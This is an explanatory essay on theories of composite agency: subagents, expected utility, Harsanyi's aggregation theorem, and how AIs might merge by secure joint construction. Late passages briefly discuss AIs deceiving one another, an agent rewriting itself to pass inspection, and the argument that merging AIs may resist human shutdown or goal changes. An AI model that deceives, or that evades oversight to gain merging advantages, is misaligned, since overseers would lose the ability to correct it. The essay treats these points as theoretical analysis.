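# Agents as coalitions of sub-agents and scale-free theories of agency

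## The idea of an agent made of agents

In decision theory, an agent has beliefs about the world, prefers some outcomes to others, and chooses its actions based on both. The usual example is a single person. But firms, families and states also seem to plan and want things, and a person can feel torn between two plans, as though several parties inside were arguing. Theories of composite agency treat an agent as a group of smaller agents. They are attempts to derive the beliefs and goals of the whole from how the parts bargain, vote, bet or pool their predictions.

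A brewery with two hundred employees can be described as expecting its rival to cut prices and wanting to keep its market share, and therefore buying a cheaper bottling line. This description would help the rival predict what happens next. An equally good description of the head of sales might be that she thinks the rival is bluffing and mostly wants her bonus. Both descriptions can be true at once, even though the brewery expects something that she doesn't. Parts of a person can be described this way too. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives the example of a person's separate drives to eat, sleep and play. Someone may fully support her group's aims while her drive to eat conflicts with one of them, such as productivity.

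A *subagent* is a part of an agent that one can usefully describe as having its own beliefs and goals. A *superagent* is a group of agents that one can usefully describe in the same way. The terms are relative, like "parent" and "child". The head of sales is a subagent of the brewery and a superagent relative to her own drives. Neither term implies anything about power. Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) mentions a university's Tea Appreciation Society, a superagent with only a little agency of its own.

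The key word in those definitions is "usefully", and the idea behind it comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three stances towards a system. In the physical stance, we predict what the system will do from the laws of physics, and in the design stance, from what it is designed for. In the intentional stance, we attribute beliefs and desires to it and work out what it would do if it were rational. We usually predict a chess computer's next move this way, by assuming that it wants to win, rather than from its voltages. Kulveit, who founded a research group on such questions in Prague, bases a working definition on this idea in the podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (AXRP, 2024). He defines an agent as a system whose description in the intentional stance is short and efficient. For example, "the cat is chasing the mouse" replaces an enormously long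 physical description.

By this test, the brewery is an agent and a crowd in a shopping mall probably isn't, because attributing wants to the crowd predicts nothing that the individual shoppers' wants don't already predict. A group doesn't need an inner life to pass. The test has no clear cutoff, and Kulveit admits that he has no satisfactory account of what separates a real superagent from agents who merely happen to be in the same place.

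The idea that a single mind might be a group predates all of this work. Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) is its best-known statement, though Minsky used "agent" to mean a small process that does one simple thing without thought. Intelligence appears only when many such processes combine. Most of Minsky's agents would therefore not count as subagents here, because they have no real beliefs or goals. Minsky also held that a mind consists of many different mechanisms, and he did not seek a single law that covers every level.

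The psychiatrist George Ainslie, in *Picoeconomics* (1992), divided the person by time instead. Ainslie argued that a reward's value to someone falls steeply at first as the delay grows and then more slowly, roughly as the size of the reward divided by one plus the delay. Suppose someone can have a reward of 4 on day 10 or a reward of 10 on day 13. On day 0, the two are worth 4/11 ≈ 0.36 and 10/14 ≈ 0.71, so she plans to wait. On day 10, they are worth 4 and 10/4 = 2.5, so she takes the smaller one. Since the earlier self can't command the later one, Ainslie described willpower as a bargain among successive selves, in which each self keeps a rule because a lapse today would lead her to expect lapses tomorrow.

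One commenter on Kulveit's post objected that several agents make a very poor model of a single human mind, and that the idea is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The commenter allowed that one *can* describe a mind that way but said the description is of little use, which is the right kind of objection given Dennett's test. Ainslie's selves are perhaps the best reply, since an agent with one settled ranking of the two rewards would not reverse itself on day 10. But they support dividing a mind into different agents over time more than they support dividing it into several agents at any one moment.

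### Expected utility

The received theory of agents has no parts in it at all. Expected utility theory gives an agent two things. Its *beliefs* are a probability distribution, that is, a number between 0 and 1 for each way the world might be, with all the numbers adding up to 1. Its goals are a *utility function*, a number for each outcome, higher for outcomes that it likes better. The expected utility of an act $A$ is the average utility of its possible outcomes $o$, with each outcome weighted by the probability that the act leads to it:

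$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\, U(o)$$

An *expected utility maximiser* is an agent that has one such distribution and one such function, and always picks the option for which this sum is highest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but burdened with an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and being dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it yields an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. The choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as the ranking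 of outcomes, which raises the question of what justifies such precise numbers.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in 1944. They started from an agent's preferences among lotteries, meaning gambles with known odds, and asked that these obey four axioms:

1. *Completeness*: of any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good.
2. *Transitivity*: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
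3. *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, then some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. *Independence*: preferring A to B implies preferring any gamble on A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

Their theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents it, is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Continuity makes it possible to measure utility. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, and would be just as happy with Bangkok as with a lottery that has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4. If Amsterdam has a utility of 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have a utility of 4. The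 two scales are equally correct because her preferences don't fix the zero or the unit.

This last point doesn't matter for a single agent, but it becomes a problem when we want to add up the utilities of several agents. Two travellers can have identical preferences over every lottery even if one loves Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option, and the theorem provides no common scale for comparing them.

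Some of the axioms are better supported than others. The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent who violates it may swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay to get A back, losing money for nothing. Completeness has weaker support, since many philosophers deny that a rational agent must rank every pair of options, even as equal. Independence has a famous counterexample, due to the economist Maurice Allais. In a draw from a hundred tickets, many people would take \$2,400 for certain over a gamble in which 33 tickets pay \$2,500, 66 pay \$2,400 and one pays nothing. Yet many of the same people, offered 34 tickets that pay \$2,400 or 33 that pay \$2,500, choose the larger prize. The second choice is the first with \$2,400 removed from the same 66 tickets in both options, so switching violates independence. Theorists of composite agents have also been most willing to give up completeness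 and independence.

### One level at a time

The four axioms are not restricted to people, so a brewery whose preferences obeyed them would count as an expected utility maximiser just as much as its head of sales would. But anyone who applies the theory has to choose whether to treat the brewery as the agent, with its employees as the means of carrying out its decisions, or to treat the employees as the agents, with the brewery reduced to wages and contracts in the environment where they make their choices.

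This is the *fixed-scale assumption* that agents exist at one level, with their beliefs and goals already formed, and that everything above or below that level is background. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the assumption explicit, describing an agent as "usually an individual person" and setting aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. This leaves a theory of how an agent's attitudes should fit together, but not of where they came from.

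Working backwards from behaviour with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can't fill that gap either. An agent whose preferences obey the axioms behaves *as if* it had a certain utility function, but several philosophers cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy have pointed out that this doesn't mean it has one. The same preferences are also consistent with the agent having incoherent beliefs and not maximising expected utility. A single mind and a well-run committee might have the same preferences, and the theorem gives no way to tell them apart.

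The theory also keeps beliefs and goals apart. In Leonard Savage's 1954 version, which derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences, beliefs are about states of the world (whether it rains) and desires are about a separate set of outcomes (whether one gets wet).

Richard Ngo, who left OpenAI to work on a general theory of agency, starts his criticism here. He grants that expected utility works well for one-off choices among fixed options, which is why game theory and much of economics rest on it. His complaints concern agents that learn. The first is that an agent builds its beliefs and goals out of the same concepts, so when a concept changes, both change with it. For example, if a firm aims to sell more cameras than anyone else, and revises its notion of a camera once telephones begin to take photographs, both its market forecast and its goal change. Richard Jeffrey's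 variant of the theory partly addresses this by assigning probability and utility to the same items, propositions. But the set of propositions is also fixed from the start, so the variant doesn't explain how an agent acquires a new one.

Ngo's second complaint is that agents often act on heuristics, rules of thumb learned by trial and error, well before they understand why these work. A shopkeeper who moves the bread to the back of the shop and sees sales rise will keep it there. She may only later form the belief that it works because customers walk past the other shelves. Her behavior is closer to reinforcement learning, in which a system repeats whatever has earned it reward, than to calculating expected utility, which she never did.

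A defender can answer that expected utility is a theory of how agents *should* choose, so no fact about how shopkeepers learn counts against it. That seems right, and neither complaint shows that any of the four axioms is wrong. But both complaints show that we need a different theory to explain how an agent comes by its beliefs and goals, or how the goals of the parts become a goal of the whole.

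Ngo wants that theory to be *scale-free*, meaning that the same rules hold for the parts, for the whole, and for the groups to which the whole belongs. One reason is that he sees so much in common between how agency works in a person's subagents, in persons, in companies and in countries that he expects one account to cover them all. This expectation is speculative, since superficially similar things can work quite differently. Another reason is that the biggest obstacle to a goal is often a rival goal in the same mind. Any goal that can learn from experience should then develop ways to avoid such conflicts or win them, much as firms and states do. In Ngo's own proposal, *coalitional agency*, agents consist of subagents that cooperate and compete at every level.

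Kulveit calls the subject "hierarchical agency". Ngo, in a comment on Kulveit's post, disliked the name because a theory can be hierarchical without being scale-free. A theory of the brewery, for instance, might have three layers with different roles, in which the owners set the aims, the managers make the plans and the workers carry them out. It wouldn't describe what happens inside a worker's head or how an alliance of breweries behaves. Coalitions, by contrast, typically divide into smaller coalitions, as a bloc of allied nations divides into countries and these into provinces. The dispute is about the label, since Kulveit also asks for a scale-free theory.

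According to *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, a fully recursive theory would have to let us split an agent into any number of subagents, recombine them into the original agent, and still have a group that suits every member. The last condition might fail because a group that suits the worker may not suit each of her drives, such as the drive to eat.

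### What a theory of wholes and parts would need

Kulveit sets three requirements for a good formalism. Its objects must be of the same type at every level. A formalism in which agents vote and produce a contract fails, because a contract isn't an agent and can't join a larger group as one. The objects must also represent intentionality, meaning beliefs and goals. He faults Cartesian frames, Scott Garrabrant's mathematical way of dividing the world into an agent and its environment, because they give the agent possible actions but no goals. Finally, the formalism must be able to describe real situations, such as a conflict between levels or a superagent that gains agency at its members' expense.

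In explaining these, he added two further demands. Different levels must be able to hold different beliefs, as the brewery and its head of sales do. One level must also be able to have goals about another. For example, a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal, and a country wants its citizens to be more patriotic. A commenter on Kulveit's post reasonably cautioned that companies and mobs are generally less agent-like than people, so the common type should allow for degrees of agency.

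Kulveit's hardest test case is the cult. In the AXRP interview he observes that cult members, if asked, approve of what they are doing. Their utility functions match the cult's, so there is no conflict in expected utility terms. Yet the members have lost agency to the cult, and an outsider might do well to model them as "slightly more robotic humans" who carry out its strategy. A formalism that passed the test could express that loss as a fact about the relation between the members and the cult.

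Such a theory would also have to describe arrangements that work well, and the opposite kind of failure, in which too much agency moves down to the parts and the superagent weakens or falls apart. In a family that functions well, the family has some agency and each member has more agency because they belong to it. Kulveit thinks of cancer as a case in which one part breaks the contract. He applies the same scheme to himself. One of his desires could set up a dictatorship over the others, but he hopes that his wish to reduce the risks from AI, his taste for good tea and his wish to spend time with his partner each do better as parts of him than they would alone.

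In its 2022 announcement, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which Kulveit founded, contrasted *horizontal* relations between agents at the same level, such as two people or two firms, with *vertical* relations between a composite agent and its parts. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes horizontal relations and gives exact definitions of cooperation, defection and threat. There is no comparably good theory of vertical relations. Social choice theory, which studies voting and other ways to combine preferences, covers only the influence of the parts on the whole. It can combine employees' preferences into a collective one, but it has no natural way to express a company's desire for its employees to change. A market includes influence in both directions, since traders move prices and prices affect what traders gain or lose.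 Its weakness, in Kulveit's view, is that traders can do nothing to one another except trade.

Kulveit believes that our understanding of how wholes relate to parts is where our understanding of conflict and cooperation was before von Neumann's work on game theory. By his account, ideas about conflict and cooperation were then informal and scattered across books on war, gambling and ethics, and few people would have guessed that one piece of mathematics underlay them. The comparison shows what success would look like, but it is little evidence that success is possible, and Kulveit himself calls the project a moonshot. Another commenter on the post pointed out that people who study economies, nations and minds normally get by with a collection of partial tools, and there may be nothing more than such a collection to find.

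For going from parts to a whole, at least, there is one exact result that meets the first of Kulveit's demands. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if the members of a group maximise expected utility, and the group does too, then under conditions that look mild the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. The group is then the same type of object as its members.

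## Adding up the members' utilities

Harsanyi's theorem is about a group that chooses among lotteries whose odds everyone accepts. The members and the group all satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so each member $i$ has a utility function $u_i$ and the group has its own, $U$. Only one condition ties the group to its members. *Pareto indifference* requires that if every member finds two lotteries equally good, the group does too. It follows, in the compact form that Mongin (1994) uses, that there are fixed numbers $a_i$ and $b$ for which

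$$U = \sum_i a_i u_i + b$$

The $a_i$ are the members' weights, and $b$ only shifts the zero of the scale. The group therefore behaves as though it added up its members' utilities, although no one assumed it would.

The weights need not be positive. In John Weymark's version of the theorem, condensed in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pareto indifference alone implies only that the group's utility is some linear combination of the members' utilities. A group that always wants the opposite of what its one member wants satisfies Pareto indifference, with a weight of −1. To exclude such groups, we need a stronger condition: the group must prefer lottery $p$ to lottery $q$ whenever at least one member prefers $p$ and none prefers $q$. A theorem in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) shows that a group whose utility is a linear combination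 meets this condition exactly when we can choose weights that are all positive. These weights may not be unique. If two members have identical utility functions, then $u_1 + u_2$ is the same function as $3u_1 - u_2$, so there is no fact about how much each of them counts.

### Why the group has to add

Suppose Alice and Bob own a brewery and must decide what to brew next. Alice's utilities are 10 for stout, 0 for lager and 6 for brown ale. Bob's are 0, 10 and 4. A lottery with a 60% chance of stout and a 40% chance of lager has an expected utility of 6 for Alice and 4 for Bob, the same as each gets from brown ale. Both partners are indifferent between the lottery and brown ale, so the brewery must be too. If it rates stout at 20 and lager at 10, it has to rate brown ale at 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16. For each beer, the brewery's utility is then twice Alice's plus Bob's.

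The general proof works the same way. Each lottery gives a list of the members' expected utilities. Two lotteries with the same list leave every member indifferent, so by Pareto indifference the group's expected utility can depend only on the list. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility for the mixture is halfway between the two original values, because expected utility is linear in probabilities. The same is true of the group's. The rule that turns lists into group utilities must therefore take midpoints to midpoints and, by the same argument with biased coins, preserve every other weighted average. Only weighted sums plus a constant do this. Multiplying the partners' utilities fails, for example, because it gives 0 for both (10, 0) and (0, 10) but 25 for their midpoint, (5, 5).

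Harsanyi's own proof was faulty, as Coulhon and Mongin (1989) point out, but several economists published sound proofs of the theorem in the following decades.

The theorem is also weaker than it looks when the members' tastes are diverse and there are few options. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) puts the utilities in a table, with a row for each member and a column for each option, and points out that if the rows are varied enough, every possible group preference is a linear combination of them. If both partners in the brewery instead rated brown ale at 7, no lottery between stout and lager would match it for both, so Pareto indifference would rule nothing out. A brewery that rated stout and lager at 0 and brown ale at −4 would fit the formula, with a weight of −1 on each partner and $b = 10$. Only the stronger condition excludes it, because both partners would prefer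 brown ale to a coin toss between the other two.

Even then, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Since each member's unit of utility is arbitrary, we can multiply all of Bob's utilities by ten and divide his weight by ten without changing anything the brewery does. Equal weights require a further assumption. *Measure of Morality* (2025) uses impartiality, which means that once we have fixed a utility scale for each person, the group must not care who has which level of utility. But we then have to solve the problem of a common scale when we choose each person's scale.

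The theorem also concerns a single, fixed set of preferences. If Bob stopped liking lager, the brewery could adopt new weights and still satisfy every condition. Coulhon and Mongin therefore treat the group's utility as a function of the members' utilities, so that one rule applies whatever the members want. A theory of how a whole gets its goals from its parts needs something like this, because the parts of a firm or a mind change what they want.

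A better-known objection matters less here. According to a comment on *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*, the economist Amartya Sen argued that Harsanyi had shown something about sums of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities but had not connected these utilities to well-being. That is a serious problem for deriving utilitarian ethics from the theorem, but working out what a group of agents will pursue does not require the connection.

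### Dividing a cake

Ngo accepts the theorem but thinks that it leaves too few ways for a group to be an agent. His example has Alice and Bob forming a merged agent that will divide cake between them. Take one cake, of which Alice gets a share $x$ and Bob gets $1 - x$, and let each partner's utility equal the amount of cake that he or she gets. With a weight of $w$ on Alice and $1 - w$ on Bob, the merged agent maximises

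$$w x + (1-w)(1-x) = (1-w) + (2w-1)\,x$$

If $w$ is above 1/2, the sum rises with $x$ and Alice gets the whole cake; if $w$ is below 1/2, Bob gets it. At exactly 1/2, the sum is 1/2 for every division, so the merged agent doesn't care how the cake is divided, and the smallest bribe could persuade it to give everything to either one. Ngo finds all three cases unsatisfactory. Alice and Bob may want an agent that values a fair division between them, and no choice of weights will produce one.

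The extreme results come from the straight-line utilities. Suppose instead that each partner's utility is the square root of his or her share, so that the first slice matters more than the last. The merged agent now maximises $w\sqrt{x} + (1-w)\sqrt{1-x}$. At the best division, moving a crumb from one partner to the other no longer changes the sum, which means that

$$\frac{w}{2\sqrt{x}} = \frac{1-w}{2\sqrt{1-x}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{w^2}{w^2 + (1-w)^2}$$

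| Weight on Alice | Her share, linear utilities | Her share, square-root utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 31% |
| 0.5 | any | 50% |
| 0.51 | 100% | 52% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 99% |

With square-root utilities, a small change in the weight changes the division only slightly, and equal weights produce equal shares. The merged agent divides the cake because doing so yields more total utility, and it still places no value on fairness itself.

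One commenter on Ngo's proposal argued that even the linear case is less troubling than it seems, because we forget what linear utility means. An agent whose utility is linear in cake is exactly as happy with half a cake as with a coin toss for a whole one. Suppose Alice and Bob can pool their ingredients to make 10 cakes for whichever of them is easier to supply, or 8 for the other, and each is equally likely to be the easier one. If they agree to split the ingredients, each gets either 5 cakes or 4, an average of 4.5. If they agree to give everything to whoever is easier to supply, each has an even chance of 10 cakes, an average of 5. With linear utility, both should choose the second agreement, and a merged agent that gave them equal weight would carry it out. People recoil from that agreement because their own utility is not linear in cake.

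Ngo granted this but replied that the deal fails if the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Each partner has a reason to misstate how many resources it takes to supply them with cake. A partner who learns that no more cake is coming has a strong reason to break the agreement. Outsiders can also exploit the agreement. For example, an ally of Alice's could offer the pair cheaper pies on the condition that Alice eats them, and the merged agent would spend Bob's resources on feeding Alice.

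That third problem depends on linearity. If the ally's discount is 1%, then with linear utilities and equal weights, Alice goes from an unsettled share to all of it. With square-root utilities, she goes from 0.5 of a pie to about 0.508, and Bob goes from 0.5 to about 0.497. The incentives to lie and to defect remain with square-root utilities. Suppose the partners agree to equal weights, and Alice then claims that cake matters twice as much to her as she first said. Maximising $2\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{1-x}$ gives her 80% of the cake instead of 50%. Bob can't refute her claim from her choices, because doubling her utility function changes no choice she would make alone. They could agree to score each partner's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1, which would block this lie but not others. Alice could claim that any share below 80% is worthless to her and that 80% or more is as good as the whole cake,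 and she would again get 80%.

Ngo thinks such problems are messy details from the perspective of expected utility theory, but hints that the theory is missing something from the perspective of coalitional agency. They don't refute Harsanyi's theorem, which takes the members' utilities as given. But they do undermine the prediction that competent groups will *become* expected utility maximisers, because the members would have to report their own utilities to get there. Theorems on truthful reporting show that any procedure is limited in how well it can get members to report truthfully.

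### Merging at the Pareto frontier

Harsanyi assumed that the group satisfies the axioms, and someone who doubts that groups are agents at all can reject that assumption. Another commenter on Ngo's proposal gave an argument about merging AIs that doesn't need the assumption. Two AIs that are going to merge should choose a merger from which no Pareto improvement is possible, since otherwise another merger would be better for at least one of them and worse for neither. They may bargain hard over which point on the Pareto frontier to choose, but neither has any reason to choose a merger that falls short of it. The commenter claimed that the mergers on the frontier are exactly those that produce an expected utility maximiser whose utility function is a weighted sum of the two AIs' utility functions.

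We can see why on a graph with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis, Bob's on the vertical axis, and a point for each plan that a merged agent could follow. If the agent may choose between plans at random, it can also reach every point on the straight line between any two of these points, so the reachable points form a region without dents. The Pareto frontier is this region's upper right edge. Through any point on this edge, we can draw a straight line with the whole region on one side. All points on the line share the same value of $w \times$ (Alice's utility) $+\ (1-w) \times$ (Bob's utility), for some $w$ from 0 to 1, and no point in the region has a higher value. An agent at the chosen point therefore maximises that weighted sum. Conversely, an agent that maximises a sum with two positive weights must be on the frontier, since a Pareto improvement would raise the sum.

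With square-root utilities, the squares of Alice's and Bob's utilities add up to 1, so the frontier is a quarter of a circle. Each weight picks out one point on it. At $w = 0.6$ the line touches the circle where Alice has 0.83 and Bob 0.55, which is the 69% division. With linear utilities, the frontier is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Every point on it has the same weighted sum if the weights are equal, and any other weights put the maximum at one of the ends.

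The coin is needed on flat stretches like this one. The commenter suggested that if Alice and Bob agree on (0.5, 0.5), they can build an agent that tosses a fair coin when it starts running and then maximises either Alice's utility or Bob's forever. Someone asked why they wouldn't simply build the agent with equal weights. The answer was that such an agent would be indifferent between the points on the line, whereas Alice and Bob care a great deal which one it reaches. The commenter admitted that if the flat stretch runs smoothly into a curve at each end, no weights single out its end points, so the coin would have to choose between agents that only approach them. Sharp corners are easier, because a range of weights leads to the same point and the partners have nothing to argue about. The commenter expected coins to be rarely necessary, because realistic agents care about more than one cake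 and their frontiers would be mostly curved.

Ngo objected to the coin toss because the loser has a strong incentive to back out, and because an agent that insists on tossing a coin between two options it finds equally good is not maximising expected utility. Harsanyi's theorem yields one weighted sum of the members' utilities, not a lottery over several such sums.

*A fungibility theorem*, which restates a result of Stuart Armstrong's, applies the same reasoning within one mind and concludes that an agent with several values should maximise the expectation of a linear combination of them. The essay presents this as a reason to maximise something, whereas the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem only describes agents who already obey its axioms. The frontier argument for groups has the same advantage, because it starts from what the members want and derives the merged agent's coherence. However,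 it assumes that the members can assess every plan in advance and build whichever agent they choose.

### Building the merged agent

Ngo mainly replied by attacking that last assumption. He asked the commenter to imagine that the two of them merge, as in a marriage, and that every point on the frontier requires a fully consistent strategy. If each spouse makes some of the decisions and they can't always talk first, their actions will sometimes clash, so they will miss the frontier. They could reach it by making one spouse a dictator who takes the other's utility into account, but the other would refuse because nothing would make the dictator keep to the arrangement once in power. So each keeps some control and accepts the inefficiency, much as countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition because they don't trust anyone with total power. Ngo considers only mergers that members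 can build from the agents they already have, and he thinks these need a standard of rationality other than Pareto optimality.

Proposals for reaching the frontier without a dictator are older than this exchange. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, began with two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they must pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have more trouble getting managers and staff to serve the owners. Two AIs might escape that trouble by creating a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then handing it everything they have. Each would need to check only once, during construction, that the new AI has the agreed goal, which Dai thought much easier than proving what program an existing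 AI is running. He suggested that any society of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily into a single agent.

Dai later named the technique *secure joint construction* and credited the underlying idea to Tim Freeman. In Freeman's version, agent A wants to prove to agent B that it runs a certain program. The two jointly monitor the construction of a replacement, A′, and both see that program installed in it. A then shuts down and leaves its resources to A′. In a merger, B also shuts down and leaves its resources to A′. To stop the second party from cheating by keeping its resources after the first has handed over its own, Dai proposed a safeguard in the successor's program. If only one agent hands over its resources, A′ acts exactly as that agent would have. A′ carries out the joint plan only once both have handed over their resources, so neither risks anything by going ahead.

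Dai raised the technique again in reply to Ngo, who said it solves the problem only for agents whose programs contain an explicit utility function. If A is a neural network that nobody can interpret, B can watch every step of the construction and still not know the successor's goals.

Ngo's second point applies even to agents whose goals are visible to others. Suppose A says that it should get more cake because it gets very angry otherwise. This may be a lie at first, but if B insists on inspecting A's program, A might benefit from rewriting itself so that it really does get angry and passes the inspection. The new temper harms A, but the extra cake may outweigh that harm.

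In response, one participant proposed that the parties consider each other's original utility functions instead of their current ones, using records of how each AI was trained, and added that a superintelligent AI could probably make a good guess even without the records. Ngo doubted this, because AIs would get better at deceiving as they got better at detecting deception, and a sincere change of values is hard to distinguish from a sustained pretence. Another suggestion was that AIs might develop ways to open their internals to each other on equal terms, because those that could would get better deals. The suggested precedent was that the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left some of each other's spies in place, since a spy could report that no attack was under way if a flock of geese set off the radar.

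Ngo also argued that agents who could discover each other's original goals wouldn't need secure joint construction. That seems hasty, because knowing what a partner wants doesn't guarantee that the partner will keep the agreement, whereas jointly building a successor does. Dai had described his aim as replacing the courts that enforce agreements, and he left bargaining as a separate problem. On that reading, secure joint construction resolves Ngo's worry about defection but not his worry about lying.

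The agents best placed to merge would be those with goals simple enough to write down and check. Ngo thinks this matters more than whether they maximise expected utility. Companies, which often merge, come fairly close to having an explicit goal in shareholder value. Kingdoms could unite by marriage, as in Spain, because the simple interests of two royal houses stood in for the complicated interests of two countries. A commenter concluded that if simple agents can combine forces and complicated ones can't, then complicated agents, including people, will feel pressure to simplify their goals before they understand what those goals should be. Ngo was more hopeful, partly because few existing agents would want their goals simplified, which gives them a shared reason to prevent a race to simplify.

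In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost, for example by merging*, Dai argued that the ability to merge may also conflict with human control. An AI that lets people shut it down or change its goals could hardly merge with one that doesn't, so it would lose any advantage merging brings. How much this matters depends on whether such mergers are possible, and no one has built one yet.

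In Dai's original message, the successor was to average its makers' probabilities as well as their utilities. Harsanyi's theorem does not support averaging the probabilities, because all the members already agree on the odds in its lotteries.

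## Members who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's members all accept the same odds, like people at a roulette table, but few real decisions are like that. Savage's framework covers decisions where members disagree about the odds. Each option is a plan that assigns an outcome to each way the world might turn out, and each member judges plans by its own probabilities and utilities. Dai's approach, the obvious one for such a group, is to average the members' probabilities and, separately, their utilities.

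Suppose Alice and Bob's brewery has a stall at a fair tomorrow. The partners will see the weather before they load the van, but they have to agree on a plan tonight. Alice's utility is 10 for serving stout and 0 for lager, and Bob's is the reverse. Alice gives rain a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.3. Consider two plans:

- Plan 1: stout if it rains, lager if it stays dry.
- Plan 2: lager if it rains, stout if it stays dry.

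Alice expects 0.8 × 10 = 8 from plan 1 and only 2 from plan 2. Bob expects 0.7 × 10 = 7 from plan 1 and 3 from plan 2. Their average probability of rain is 0.55, and if the brewery gives Alice's utilities a weight of 0.4 and Bob's 0.6, it rates stout at 4 and lager at 6. Plan 1 then scores 0.55 × 4 + 0.45 × 6 = 4.9 and plan 2 scores 5.1, so the brewery chooses plan 2, even though both owners think it is much worse.

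Changing the weights doesn't help much. If the brewery gives rain a probability of $q$ and weights the partners' utilities by $w$ and $1-w$, plan 1 beats plan 2 by

$$10\,(2q-1)(2w-1)$$

This is positive only if $q$ and $w$ are both above 1/2 or both below it. So the brewery agrees with its owners only if it leans towards the same partner on the weather and on the beer.

### The impossibility theorems

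Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that the problem extends beyond averaging. They considered any procedure in which the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs and its values only on the members' values. They required that the group adopt any belief its members share and that its choices be Pareto optimal. The only procedures that meet all these conditions take the group's beliefs from a single member, whatever the others think.

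That theorem is about a procedure that has to work for every possible set of members. *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin 1993; journal version 1995) showed that even a particular group, with its own beliefs and tastes, usually can't find a compromise.

We can see why by adding a third beer. Let both partners rate brown ale at 6, and let plans include coin tosses between beers. If the brewery is indifferent whenever both partners are, Harsanyi's argument about midpoints applies again, and the brewery's expected utility for a plan must be $a$ times Alice's plus $b$ times Bob's, plus a constant, where each partner's expected utility uses that partner's own probabilities. The brewery's gain from replacing lager with another beer is then as follows:

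| Replace lager with | Gain from doing so if it rains | Gain from doing so if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Stout | $8a - 3b$ | $2a - 7b$ |
| Brown ale | $4.8a - 1.2b$ | $1.2a - 2.8b$ |

The entry $8a - 3b$, for instance, is Alice's 0.8 × 10 weighted by $a$, minus Bob's 0.3 × 10 weighted by $b$. If the brewery has its own probability $q$ of rain and its own fixed utility for each beer, its gain on the rainy side must be $q/(1-q)$ times its gain on the dry side, whichever beer replaces the lager. The two rows must therefore have the same ratio of rainy gain to dry gain, and cross-multiplying gives $10ab = 0$. One of the weights is zero, so one partner supplies both the brewery's beliefs and its tastes.

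For larger groups, the result depends on how varied the members are. Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, gives the exact conditions in a setting like this one, where outcomes can be lotteries with agreed odds:

- If no member's probabilities are a weighted sum of the others', the group's utility function must be that of one member.
- If no member's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant, the group's probabilities must be those of one member.
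- If both are true, the same member supplies both.

As before, Pareto indifference alone also allows a group that wants the opposite of what this member wants. The stronger condition from Harsanyi's setting, that the group side with any member whom no one opposes, now rules out even dictatorship, because if Alice rules, the brewery is indifferent whenever she is, even when Bob has a preference. With two members, no group preference can then satisfy all the conditions unless the members have the same probabilities or one's utility function is a rescaled or reversed copy of the other's.

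That last exception covers the brewery before we added brown ale. With only two beers, Bob's tastes are the reverse of Alice's. The brewery can then compromise without ever contradicting its owners by giving Bob a fifth of Alice's weight, but only if it assigns rain a probability of 0.925, which is higher than either owner's estimate. That doesn't seem like a sensible way to combine two forecasts.

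Another way out is to keep unanimity but let the group's utilities depend on the state of the world, which Mongin shows removes the paradox. Suppose the brewery adds the partners' expected utilities, with $a = b = 1$. Replacing lager with brown ale is then worth 3.6 if it rains and −1.6 if it stays dry, so the brewery prefers brown ale in the rain and lager in the dry, although neither partner's tastes depend on the weather. But we can then no longer infer the group's beliefs from its choices. Anyone who doubles the brewery's probability of rain relative to dry weather can halve its rainy-day utilities and predict the same choices. Mongin also tried an intermediate theory, which allows state-dependent utilities but uses hypothetical choices to fix the probabilities, and versions of the impossibility came back.

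### Agreeing for contradictory reasons

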